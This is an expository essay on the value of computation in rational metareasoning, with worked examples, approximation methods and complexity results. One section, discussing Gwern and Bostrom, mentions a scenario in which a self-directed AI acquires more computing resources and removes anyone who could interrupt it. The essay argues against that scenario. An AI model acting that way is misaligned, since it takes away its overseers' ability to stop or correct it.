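# The value of computation: why it is intractable to calculate exactly, and how far myopic approximations and learned policies go

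## Choosing what to compute as a decision problem

The value of computation is the benefit a system can expect from computing further before it acts, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses to do so. The concept comes from rational metareasoning, a field on the border of artificial intelligence, decision theory and cognitive science that studies how a program or a person should use limited thinking time. There is rarely enough time to work everything out, so a program needs some way to determine which calculations to run and when to stop. A simple program follows a fixed rule, such as "search six moves deep, then play". A more flexible program has a second decision procedure that selects the first one's calculations one at a time.

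A chess player with ten minutes left and three playable moves faces two kinds of decision. Which move to play is the *object-level* problem, because it concerns an action in the world. Whether to analyse another line or stop and move, and which line to analyse, is the *metalevel* problem, which recurs after every line. A quiet rook move may be the best one to play but a poor one to analyse, because the player can already guess where it leads and analysis is unlikely to change her mind. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) criticise classical game programs on the same grounds, because they explore moves in a fixed order and waste effort on lines that are unpromising or highly predictable.

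Hay and colleagues trace the idea to two papers of 1968. In one, the decision analyst Matheson applied Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, which values information by how much it should improve a decision, to computation. In the other, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search this way. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) recount in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* that Good had already distinguished two standards of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources inference uses, while Type II takes those resources into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the formal treatment of the metalevel as a sequence of decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

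### A decision process over beliefs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of a choice made in stages. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability for each state that an action might lead to, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually by working backwards. The value of a state is the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state that any available action gives.

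In an ordinary MDP the states describe the outside world. A *metalevel MDP* has the same structure, but its states describe what the system believes. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and who can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to one city at a time. The parts are these:

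- A state $b$ is a belief: a probability distribution over the unknown quantities $\theta$ that matter to the decision. For the manager, $\theta$ holds each city's chance of serious damage.
- The actions are the computations $c$ (simulate this city, simulate that one) and one special action, written $\bot$, which ends deliberation.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that running $c$ in belief $b$ leads to each possible revised belief $B'$.
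- The reward for a computation is negative, $-\mathrm{cost}(c)$. The reward for stopping is the expected worth of the best action on present beliefs:

$$U(b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,[\,U_a(\theta)\,]$$

Here $a$ ranges over actions in the world, or over whole plans if the problem requires them, and $U_a(\theta)$ is how well $a$ turns out if the unknown quantities are $\theta$.

The stopping reward is the system's own estimate of how well it will do, so a system with a bad model of the world will also misjudge when it has thought enough. To specify the transition probabilities, the system must predict, before running a computation, how the result will change its beliefs. Horvitz and colleagues write this prediction as a probability distribution over future probability distributions. For example, before running a simulation, the manager can say that it has an even chance of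 showing damage and what she would believe after either result.

### The value of a computation, and the cheap estimate of it

Write $V^*(b)$ for the value of belief $b$ to a system that makes every later choice optimally. It is either the reward for stopping now or the value of the best computation followed by optimal choices, whichever is larger:

$$V^*(b) = \max\Big\{\,U(b),\; \max_c \big(-\mathrm{cost}(c) + \mathbb{E}\,[V^*(B')]\big)\Big\}$$

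The value of computation, VOC, is what a system gains by running $c$ and then continuing optimally, compared with stopping at once:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}\,[V^*(B')] - \mathrm{cost}(c) - U(b)$$

The optimal rule is then short. Run the computation with the highest VOC, and stop when none is positive.

The difficulty is the term $V^*$ on the right, because computing it means solving the whole problem. A computation's value depends partly on the future computations it makes possible. Those make further computations possible, and the tree of possible beliefs grows with each step. Oh and Gobet (2025) note this dependence on future computations in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, in a review that traces the idea from models of human planning to the training of language models. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes the metalevel problem as at least as hard as the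 underlying problem and often harder, and reports that most recent studies have used greedy or approximate solutions or been limited to small state spaces.

The most common approximation changes one symbol. It replaces $V^*$ with $U$, as if the system had to act as soon as the computation finished:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b) = \mathbb{E}\,[U(B')] - \mathrm{cost}(c) - U(b)$$

This is the *myopic estimate*. It takes little compute because $U$ requires only a comparison of the available actions under present beliefs. The controller goes through the possible results of each candidate computation once, without examining the tree of computations that could follow. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald called the underlying premise the single-step assumption, built a game-playing program on it, and showed that it is untenable in general. Callaway and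 colleagues state that the myopic rule is optimal if computation has diminishing returns, so that each further step improves the decision by less than the step before. When returns do not diminish, a controller following the rule stops computing too early.

An upper limit is available too. The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning $\theta$ outright before acting:

$$\mathrm{VPI}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,\big[\max_a U_a(\theta)\big] - U(b)$$

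Computing about $\theta$ can never be worth more than this, even if it takes no time or other resources. Horvitz and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the expected value of perfect computation, for a system that is uncertain about what its own calculation would give if finished.

A tornado example with invented numbers shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose there is one city. Evacuating it has a utility of -3, while leaving people in place has a utility of -10 if serious damage occurs and 0 otherwise. The manager initially considers every chance of damage from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the average is one half. Staying therefore has an expected utility of -5, so on her present beliefs she evacuates, and $U(b) = -3$. Running a simulation reduces utility by 0.05. It reports "damage" with probability equal to the true chance of damage, and "no damage" otherwise.

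One simulation cannot change her decision. Even if it shows no damage, her estimate of the chance of damage falls only from one half to one third, staying still costs 3.33 on average, and she evacuates anyway. The myopic estimate is therefore $-0.05$, and a myopic controller stops before running any simulations. But two simulations showing no damage would lower her estimate to one quarter. Staying would then cost 2.5 on average, a saving of 0.5, and the chance of two such results is one third. If she runs one simulation, and a second only if the first shows no damage, she can expect to save about 0.17 and spend 0.075 on simulations. The true value of the first simulation is therefore at least 0.09, not negative as the myopic estimate implies, and the value of perfect information is 0.45.

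In his 1995 essay *Rationality and Intelligence*, quoted on the reading-notes website CogSci Summaries, Russell observed that metalevel systems of the time were also myopic, and that a computation may not improve the decision until others have followed it.

### Tools that choose their own computations

Choosing computations well saves resources, and the writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it can also make an AI more intelligent. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued from 2011 on that advanced AI could remain a tool that, like Google Maps, calculates and displays an answer and leaves the acting to people. Gwern replies that tools are at an economic disadvantage because a person in the loop slows everything down. Gwern also argues that a tool gets better at answering questions if it can take actions, many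 of which never reach the outside world, such as selecting the data to train on, setting the learning rate and designing the network itself.

The innermost layer consists of what Gwern calls "actions internal to a computation". A neural network can choose which parts of its input to attend to, when to consult an external memory and how long to keep computing. A network that stops early on easy images and continues on hard ones can match the accuracy of one with a fixed number of passes while using less computing. According to a footnote, a network trained only to minimise error will spend as much time as possible on every problem, so its designers have to include a penalty for each iteration in the metalevel reward. The size of the penalty depends on the price of the hardware and on what the answer is worth to people.

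Gwern concludes from this that any good tool should have some agency, and offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always behave as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever actions help.

That is right about the best agent and the best tool, but we can conclude much less from it about the systems people can build. Gwern grants part of this, noting that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it can be harder to implement and more expensive to train. Metareasoning adds a more specific reason for doubt, because the optimal chooser of computations usually takes too much computation to be practical, and an approximate chooser can do worse than having no chooser. In the tornado example, the rigid instruction "run two simulations, then decide" nets about 0.07, while the myopic controller,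 which is free to choose, runs none and nets zero.

Gwern quotes a passage from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which suggests that software sophisticated enough to plan its own search might plan to acquire more computing resources and remove anyone who could interrupt it. A metalevel MDP as defined above doesn't include such actions, since the system can only compute or stop. Self-direction in this narrow sense doesn't imply goals in the outside world. But even planning the search, the harmless part of Bostrom's scenario, requires a controller that takes later computations into account. If real systems can compute only myopic estimates, the agency inside a good tool may stay shallow and consist of many small judgements about the next step.

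### Three meanings of "deep"

Whether self-direction is shallow depends on what we measure. We could measure at least three things: how far ahead the controller looks, how long a run of computation it produces, and how much it has learned in training about long-run effects.

*Lookahead depth* is the number of future computations that the controller takes into account when it values the next one. The myopic estimate has a depth of one, while an exact solution of the metalevel MDP takes into account every computation that might follow. One compromise is the blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues, which looks many computations ahead but assumes that they all concern the same option. Under this policy, the chess player would consider what five minutes on the knight sacrifice might reveal, but not whether to divide the five minutes between two moves.

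A controller that uses a short-sighted test can still run for a long time, because it can repeat the test after every step. Horvitz and colleagues built such a loop for a medical problem. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. The recommendation depends on the probability of respiratory failure, which the program calculates from a network of 37 linked variables while delay may be harming her. The program checks whether a further stretch of computing is worth the delay, computes for that stretch, and checks again. In their tests, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability halved about every 36 seconds. One way of splitting up the network gave 144 subproblems at roughly twelve seconds each, so a complete calculation would have taken nearly half an hour. The bounds could settle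 the decision well before that, but the loop has no preset limit, and a patient with an ambiguous condition could keep it running through dozens of checks. A myopic loop stops at the first belief from which no single step looks worthwhile, even if several steps together would be, as happens in the tornado example before the first simulation.

The formula for VOC mentions only one computation, but it is exact because $V^*$ already includes the effects of everything that comes later. A controller that has learned a good enough approximation of $V^*$ could therefore look one step ahead and still choose well. Russell and Wefald's framework allows for this. Notes on their 1991 book at CogSci Summaries list two simplifications that later writers often merge. A meta-greedy algorithm considers one computation at a time but may estimate its ultimate effects, while the single-step assumption has the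 system act immediately after that computation. A program can be meta-greedy without making the single-step assumption, provided it has some way to estimate those ultimate effects.

Russell's 1995 essay raised the possibility of learning such knowledge from past computations. Horvitz and colleagues proposed analysing the value of computation offline and compiling the results into a control strategy, to avoid the overhead of calculating it in real time. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and reward, to train a policy that reads the current state of a search and picks the next computation. Both methods still face the hard problem, but they move the work from the moment of decision to an earlier period of analysis or training. Their stored estimates are good only to the extent that new problems resemble the ones that produced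 them.

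## A small sampling problem solved exactly

In the Bernoulli selection problem, which Hay and colleagues use to study optimal metalevel policies, a program must pick one of several options. Each option either succeeds, worth 1, or fails, worth 0. The options' success rates are unknown, and at first every rate from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely. Before picking, the program may run simulations. A simulation of an option succeeds with probability equal to that option's true success rate, and each simulation subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from the program's total reward.

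The program's beliefs reduce to counts. If it has seen $s$ successes and $f$ failures from an option, its estimate of the success rate is

$$\mu = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The same number is the probability that the next simulation of that option will succeed. The program can therefore predict exactly how a computation might change its beliefs, which is rarely possible with real computations.

### A sure 0.7 against an unknown rate

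Suppose there are two options. One is worth 0.7 for certain. The other has an unknown success rate, with an initial mean of 0.5, so a program that had to act now would take the sure option. Each simulation of the unknown option subtracts 0.001 from the final payoff.

As in the tornado example, one sample can't change the decision, because even a success raises the unknown option's mean only to 2/3. The myopic estimate is therefore -0.001, and the myopic policy stops without sampling.

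Two successes in a row, which have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, raise the mean to 3/4. The program then gains 0.05 by switching to the unknown option, so a plan of up to two samples gains 0.0167 on average. The plan ends if the first sample is a failure, so it uses 1.5 samples on average and nets about 0.015 after the deduction for sampling.

Longer plans do even better. The table shows what the program gains if it runs a batch of fixed size and then takes the option with the higher mean.

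| Samples in the batch | Gain before costs | Gain after costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | -0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0147 |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0220 |
| 6 | 0.0321 | 0.0261 |
| 9 | 0.0355 | 0.0265 |
| 12 | 0.0374 | 0.0254 |
| 20 | 0.0403 | 0.0203 |

Nine is the best size for a fixed batch. If the program runs the nine samples one at a time, it can stop at the third failure or the seventh success, because no later result in the batch could then change its choice. With this stopping rule, it uses 5.6 samples on average and has a net gain of 0.030. Learning the true success rate outright would be worth 0.045, so the optimal policy's net gain is between 0.030 and 0.045, compared with zero for the myopic policy.

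### When an optimal policy has to stop

Finding the optimal policy by working backwards requires a last step, but the problem doesn't limit the number of samples. Hay and colleagues first prove that an optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If a policy's expected number were higher, its expected cost would exceed the value of perfect information, and stopping at once would be better.

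In their version, perfect information means knowing whether the option will actually succeed when chosen. This knowledge is worth 0.15 in the example, which limits the average number of samples to 150. But simulations can reveal only the option's success rate. Knowing that rate is worth 0.045, so the same argument gives a limit of 45.

A limit on the average still allows some runs to be very long. Hay and colleagues get a limit on every run by comparing the optimal policy with the myopic one. If the myopic policy computes in some belief, the optimal policy does too, because sampling once and then stopping is one of its options. The optimal policy sometimes also computes where the myopic policy stops, as the 0.7 example shows. But if the myopic policy stops in a belief and would also stop in every belief that further computation could lead to, the optimal policy stops as well.

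We can see why by considering a plan that keeps sampling anyway. The plan stops right after its last sample, so the myopic estimate of that sample's value is correct, and it is zero or negative. The plan therefore loses nothing by dropping that sample. The sample before it is then the last one and can be dropped for the same reason, and so on back to the start.

This result doesn't cover the initial belief in the 0.7 example. After one success, a second sample has a myopic estimate of 2/3 × 0.05 - 0.001, or about 0.032, so the myopic policy would sample there if it ever reached that belief. The result does apply later on, because each new sample moves the mean less than the one before. Write $\lambda$ for the worth of the sure option and $n$ for the number of samples so far. One more sample improves the decision most when the two options are level, and the improvement is then $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$.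 The myopic policy therefore stops whenever

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c} - 3$$

For $\lambda = 0.7$ and $c = 0.001$ the right-hand side is 207. The myopic policy therefore stops in every belief with at least 207 samples, and since $n$ can only grow, so does the optimal policy.

That makes the problem finite, with 21,736 pairs of counts that total at most 207 samples. A program gives each pair with 207 samples its stopping value, the larger of 0.7 and the mean. It then steps back one sample at a time and compares the value of stopping with the average value of the two beliefs that could follow, minus $c$. The work grows with the square of $1/c$, so halving $c$ roughly quadruples it.

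When each sample subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, ten times as much as before, the problem is small enough to solve by hand. The formula gives a limit of 18 samples, but checking each belief shows that the myopic policy stops everywhere from nine samples on, which leaves 45 beliefs to work through. The optimal policy samples until it sees either a failure, after which it takes the sure option, or three successes, after which it takes the unknown option. After two successes, taking the unknown option immediately would gain 0.05, while another sample followed by the best continuation is worth 0.065. After three, taking it gains 0.1 and continuing is worth only 0.098. The optimal policy uses 1.83 samples on average and nets 0.0067, while the myopic policy again nets zero.

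In some selection problems, the optimal policy has no upper limit on the number of samples it may take. Hay and colleagues give an example with a sure option worth 1/2 and another whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If the penalty for each sample is small enough, the optimal policy keeps sampling at least while that difference is -1, 0 or 1. Two samples starting from a tie produce another tie with probability 4/9 (the paper prints 1/3, which appears to be a slip), and the program is then back where it began. The chance of a tie after every two samples, through 20 samples, is about 3 in 10,000, and it stays above zero however many samples are taken.

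An optimal policy can therefore lose more utility to sampling than the decision was ever worth. It can't recover what it has already lost, and the next sample is as informative as the first. With the uniform prior, by contrast, the two-hundredth sample barely moves the mean, so there is a fixed limit on the number of samples.

### Why a few samples can be worth nothing

In the table above, the first sample adds nothing, the second adds 0.0167, and later increments mostly shrink. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analyse this pattern in problems where someone must find the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. They show that the value of measuring is only "eventually concave", which means that returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough, but may increase before that. The value can follow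 an S-curve as the number of measurements grows, flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

The start is flat because information has value only if it changes a decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains this using the set of beliefs for which a given action is best. If the current belief lies well inside that set, a result that moves the belief only a little leaves it inside, so the action stays the same and the result has no value. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the effect in 1984.

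Whitmeyer's own contribution is to object to treating this as a law about information, since whether small amounts are worthless depends on how we measure amounts. If we measure them by how far the results move beliefs on average, and the decision-maker can pick the most useful experiment of each size, then even the smallest amount has positive value, and returns never increase. A small amount of information can be a rare but decisive result. In the 0.7 example, a computation that revealed the true success rate one time in a hundred, and otherwise revealed nothing, would be worth 0.00045 from the first run.

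I think this objection is correct but of little use to a program, which has to choose from the computations it can run. If its only computation is a noisy simulation, it can't exchange that for a rare decisive one of the same size. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) compares learning from a single success-or-failure experiment to judging a baseball player after one turn at bat. As a quick check, it recommends calculating the value of one experiment and then the value of two together. If the second adds more than the first, the myopic estimate is a poor guide.

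The S-curve also affects how many options are worth considering. Frazier and Powell find that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. One of their calculations divides 50 measurements among up to 50 alternatives. When the measurements are very noisy, the best even split is to pick eight alternatives arbitrarily and measure only those. Measuring all 50 once would leave each on the flat part of its curve.

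Frazier and Powell's remedy still looks one step ahead, but it counts a run of repeated measurements of one alternative as a single step. For each alternative, it finds the number of measurements with the highest average value per measurement, then ranks the alternatives by that average. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, Powell's annotated list of his group's papers, reports that this rule does well where the S-curve is pronounced and that the single-measurement rule does poorly there. The single-measurement rule has better support where returns diminish. For that case, *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) proves a bound on how far the rule can fall short with a limited number of measurements.

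### Which option to sample

With one unknown option, the program only has to determine when to stop, but with several it must also determine which one to sample, and the number of beliefs grows rapidly. For 25 unknown options and at most 100 samples in total, there are about $2 \times 10^{40}$ possible sets of counts.

Some problems of this kind have a shortcut called an index rule. It scores each option using only what the program knows about that option, then picks the option with the highest score, so the program never has to consider combinations of options. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates the idea with Pandora's box, a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps the contents of one open box.

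In Scully and Terenin's example, the agent already has an open box worth 10. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing with equal probability, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing, and opening either costs 1. Opening one box and then stopping gains an average of 1 for box 1 and 0.6 for box 2, so a one-step rule opens box 1 first. But the agent can open the other box if the first one it opens is empty. With that option, starting with box 2 is worth 11.4 on average, and starting with box 1 is worth 11.3. So looking only one step ahead can make a program choose the wrong computation, as well as stop too early. The loss here is only 0.1, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other instances.

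The correct score for a box is the smallest value the agent could already hold that would make opening the box pointless. For box 1 that is 12, since a half chance of improving from 12 to 14 is worth exactly the cost of 1. For box 2 it is 13. The agent opens box 2 first because its score is higher, and stops when it holds a value above every remaining score. This rule is optimal for any number of boxes.

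Hay and colleagues show that no such rule can work for metalevel problems in general. Their example has three options:

- Option 1 is worth -1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.
- Option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.
- Option 3 has a known value $\lambda$.

The program can learn the exact value of option 1 or option 2 for 0.2 each. The problem has only nine states, so we can check every plan.

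If $\lambda = 0$, the best plan that starts with option 1 gains 0.05 over stopping at once, and the best plan that starts with option 2 gains 0.0125. If $\lambda = 1$, the gains are 0.1375 and 0.2. The better computation switches from option 1 to option 2, although neither option has changed. An index rule scores each option using only that option's state, so it must rank options 1 and 2 the same way in both cases.

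The reason is that the program can take option 2 without examining it. When $\lambda = 0$, option 2 is already the best choice on present beliefs, and if the program finds that it is worth only 0.25, it has nothing good to switch to unless it examines another option. When $\lambda = 1$, that finding is immediately useful because the program can take a sure 1 instead. If the program had to examine an option before taking it, as in Pandora's box, the scores would be 1.1 and 1.35, and starting with option 2 would be right for both values of $\lambda$.

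Metalevel problems usually resemble the version of Pandora's problem in which the agent may take a box without opening it, since a chess player may play a move without analysing it. In this version, the best order of computations can depend on their results. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes an example with three boxes, due to the economist Laura Doval. The optimal policy opens box A first, and the contents of A determine which of the other two to open next.

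Hay and colleagues did find that, for any belief, the values of $\lambda$ at which computing is worthwhile form a single interval. If the known alternative is good enough, the program should take it, and if it is bad enough, it doesn't affect the choice among the others. Between those extremes, a program has to consider the alternatives when it values a computation.

### Looking far ahead in one direction

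The blinkered policy looks far ahead along one option at a time, which avoids most of the combinations. It still takes account of the alternatives by comparing each option with the best of the others, whose value it holds fixed at the current mean. Each comparison has the same form as the 0.7 example, with one unknown option against a fixed value, so the program can solve it exactly. The program then runs one simulation of the option with the highest result, updates its beliefs, and repeats the process.

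The values the policy calculates are never below the myopic estimates and never above the true ones. With a single unknown option the policy is optimal, so it would find the best plan in the 0.7 example. It also takes little computation. A one-option problem never needs more than $1/(4c) - 3$ samples, or 247 when $c = 0.001$, whatever the fixed value is. Hay and colleagues solved the one-option problem for 129 evenly spaced fixed values and interpolated between them. For that $c$, the table has about four million entries, whether there are two options or 25.

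In tests with 25 options, a wide range of sampling costs and 1,000 trials, the blinkered policy had clearly lower regret than the several other policies tested. Regret was how much less the chosen option was worth than the best one, plus the cost of all samples. The myopic policy's regret stopped decreasing as sampling costs fell, because the policy soon reached a belief in which no single sample could change its choice.

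At the start all 25 options have a mean of 1/2, so one success would put an option ahead, and the myopic policy samples. After the first success the leader's mean is 2/3. A success for an untried option would only tie it with the leader, and a failure for the leader would lower its mean to 1/2, the same as the untried options. No single sample therefore has any value, and the policy stops, usually after one or two samples. The option it picks has an expected success rate of 0.67, while the best of the 25 averages 0.96. Making the penalty for each sample a thousand times smaller wouldn't change this, because the policy values the next sample at zero.

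The comparison also included UCB1, a popular rule for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings. UCB1 favours options that have a high average so far or few trials. Hay and colleagues gave it good stopping rules, but it still chose its samples less well than the blinkered policy. They argue that UCB1 avoids options with low estimates more than it should because it is designed for a different problem. A gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, but simulating a bad option takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

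*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) uses an earlier form of the blinkered idea. Tolpin and Shimony ran into the problem while tuning the settings of industrial imaging machines. The myopic rule almost never tested a setting whose quality was very uncertain, even one likely to prove best after several measurements. Their estimate is the highest net value among fixed batches of measurements of one item. In the 0.7 example, the best batch is nine measurements, worth 0.0265. The later version also allows for stopping partway through, which raises the value to at least 0.030. Either value is high enough for the program to start sampling.

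In simulations with five items and a budget of ten measurements, Tolpin and Shimony also tried a method that considered every possible set of measurements. It did only marginally better than the blinkered estimate, despite doing exponentially more work. These tests were small, however, and the worst case is much less favourable. With free measurements, a fixed budget and $n$ items whose measurements don't reinforce each other, they prove that the blinkered rule collects at least $1/n$ of the value an optimal plan would. They also construct problems in which it does hardly better than that, because the best plan divides the budget among all the items while the blinkered rule spends everything on one.

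The same weakness appears in a milder form in Pandora's box. Each box allows only one computation, so looking many steps ahead at a single box is the same as looking one step ahead. The blinkered policy therefore opens box 1 first and gets 11.3, as the one-step rule does.

The method also depends on the options being independent, so that computing about one reveals nothing about the others. Tolpin and Shimony tested it on items arranged in a chain, each with a value close to its neighbour's. As they strengthened the links between neighbours, a rule based on the value of measuring several different items once each eventually outperformed the blinkered rule. Several measurements along the chain can together be worth more than the sum of their separate values, and a policy that evaluates one item at a time misses this extra value. Options in a search tree are often linked in this way, and when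 Hay and colleagues applied their methods to Go, they applied their estimates only to the choice among moves at the top of the tree.

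## Three selection problems proved hard

A problem with a huge number of possible beliefs can still be easy to solve. Pandora's box with 25 boxes is one example, because the index rule solves it after one short calculation per box. Showing that a problem has no such shortcut takes a proof. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) gave such proofs for three problems and argued that most metareasoning systems have to deal with at least one of them.

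The proofs use two standard measures of difficulty. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. It is *PSPACE-hard* if a fast method for it would do the same for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Fast" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder still.

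To prove that a new problem is hard, a researcher shows how to rewrite each case of a known hard problem as a case of the new one. This rewriting is called a reduction. Anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could then solve the old one quickly too.

### Dividing time among algorithms

A newspaper company receives the next day's orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for its trucks in three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each city and can improve each plan with an anytime algorithm, which returns its best answer so far whenever the company stops it. A performance profile gives the savings in a city as a function of the time spent computing its routes. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that the company knows all three profiles exactly, so it only has to divide the five hours among the cities.

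In their example, five hours of computing can save at most 2.5, for instance with three hours on the first city and two on the second. Six hours can save 4 if the company spends them all on the third city. A company that had started on the five-hour plan couldn't switch to the six-hour plan on learning it had an extra hour. In the third city's profile, the first five hours save at most 2.5, since no five-hour plan saves more. The sixth hour therefore adds at least 1.5, while the first five average 0.5 or less.

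The theorem is about deciding whether, for any number of such profiles, some division of the time reaches a given total. The reduction starts from the knapsack problem, in which a hiker has items with known weights and values and must decide whether a load worth at least $V$ fits within a weight limit $C$. An item of weight $c$ and value $v$ becomes a routing problem on which the algorithm saves nothing for the first $c$ hours, then saves one unit per hour until it has saved $v$, and then stops improving. The company has $C + V$ hours and wants to save $V$.

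If three items have weights 3, 2 and 2 and values 4, 3 and 2, with a weight limit of 4 and a target of 5, the company has nine hours and wants to save 5. Saving 5 takes at least five productive hours, which leaves at most four for the unproductive starts. The company must therefore find routing problems whose starts take at most four hours in total and whose possible savings add up to at least 5, which is the hiker's question again. It can do this by spending five hours on the second problem and four on the third. If it works on the first problem at all, it can't save more than 4.

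A computer can check a proposed division of the hours by simple addition, so the problem is also *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that their reduction proves only *weak* NP-completeness, because knapsack is hard only when the numbers in it are very large. With moderate numbers, a program can find the best division by filling in a table of the best savings for every amount of time, using the first problem alone, then the first two, and so on. Dividing 300 minutes among ten problems, in whole minutes, takes fewer than half a million comparisons, which a computer can do in under a second.

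The problem becomes easy, whatever the numbers, if every profile has diminishing returns, meaning that its slope never increases. The company can then give each minute to the problem where that minute saves the most. Moving a minute to the steepest profile from one with a smaller slope would save at least as much, and no profile has a larger gain later that this choice could miss.

Dean and Boddy (1988) used this condition in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, which gave anytime algorithms their name. In their example, a robot must classify objects on a conveyor belt before each one reaches the end, so the problems have different deadlines. The robot still schedules by steepest slope, but it fills in the schedule backwards from the last deadline, because only objects with late deadlines can use the late minutes. For procedures that yield nothing until they finish, Dean and Boddy cite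 a table-filling method whose running time depends on the size of the numbers.

Real algorithms often break the condition. Many have a set-up phase that produces no improvement, like the flat starts in the reduction. Conitzer and Sandholm also mention route-finding programs that improve a tour by exchanging two of its links at a time. When no such exchange helps, the program can try exchanging three, and savings may pick up again after a flat stretch. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) note that plots of solution quality from real algorithms rarely show smoothly diminishing returns. One of their examples is motion planning, where the quality of a robot's path can jump when the planner finds a way around the other side of an obstacle.

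*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) studied a version in which a late plan is worthless. For example, an agent going to the airport can work out the details of a plan to take a bus only until the bus leaves. If two unfinished plans each need five more minutes and both expire in six, the agent should put all its effort into one, because splitting the time evenly would finish neither. The paper proved, also by a reduction from knapsack, that maximising the chance of finishing some plan in time is NP-hard even when the agent knows every deadline. With known deadlines, a table-filling method again works if the numbers are moderate, according to *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024).

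They also tested how much an agent loses by approximating. For each plan, their greedy rule finds the run length that gives the largest reduction per minute in the logarithm of the chance of failure. It gives one unit of time to the plan with the best rate, then recalculates. Because it values whole runs, it can still choose a plan whose chance of failure doesn't fall at first. Frazier and Powell's remedy for the S-curve works the same way.

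Across all the test problems, which had 2 to 100 plans, the greedy rule produced a plan in time in 77% of runs on average, compared with 60% for a schedule designed for diminishing returns and 38% for choosing plans at random. Shperberg and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy only for some problems with two plans. On those problems, the optimal policy succeeded 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the greedy rule, but in one case it took 147 seconds, compared with 0.07 for the greedy rule. Nobody knows the optimum for 100 plans, so we can't tell how far the greedy rule falls short of it there.

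### Choosing which option to evaluate first

When performance profiles are known, the only difficulty is deciding how to allocate the time. Conitzer and Sandholm's next problem adds uncertainty about what a computation will find. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. Not digging is worth 1 because it saves the cost of digging. Finding gold at site A would be worth 5, silver at site B 3, and copper at site C 2, while an empty site is worth 0. The robot has five units of time to test the sites.

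| Site | Chance of metal | Length of test | Accuracy of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (gold) | 1/8 | 2 | correct with probability 14/15 |
| B (silver) | 1/2 | 3 | always correct |
| C (copper) | 1/2 | 2 | always correct |

The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot uses its last two units to test for gold, the only metal worth more. If there is none, it tests for copper. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without testing. The best plans that test for copper or gold first are worth 2.25 and 2.23.

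A myopic rule finds the same plan here, because silver also has the highest value as a single test. The theorem shows that no fast rule can choose the right first test in every such problem, unless every problem in NP can be solved fast. Conitzer and Sandholm ask only about the first test because a complete plan must cover every sequence of results, and writing it down could take exponential time. The problem stays NP-hard even if each option allows at most one test with two possible results, and every option turns out to be worth -1, 0 or 1.

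The reduction again starts from knapsack. Each item becomes an option that is almost certainly worth -1 but has a tiny chance, proportional to the item's value, of being worth 1. Testing it takes as many units of time as the item weighs. Another option is worth exactly 0. The program will never take an untested option, so it can gain only by finding one that is worth 1. Because the chances are so small, the chance of finding at least one is almost the sum of the separate chances. The best set of tests is therefore the most valuable load that fits in the knapsack.

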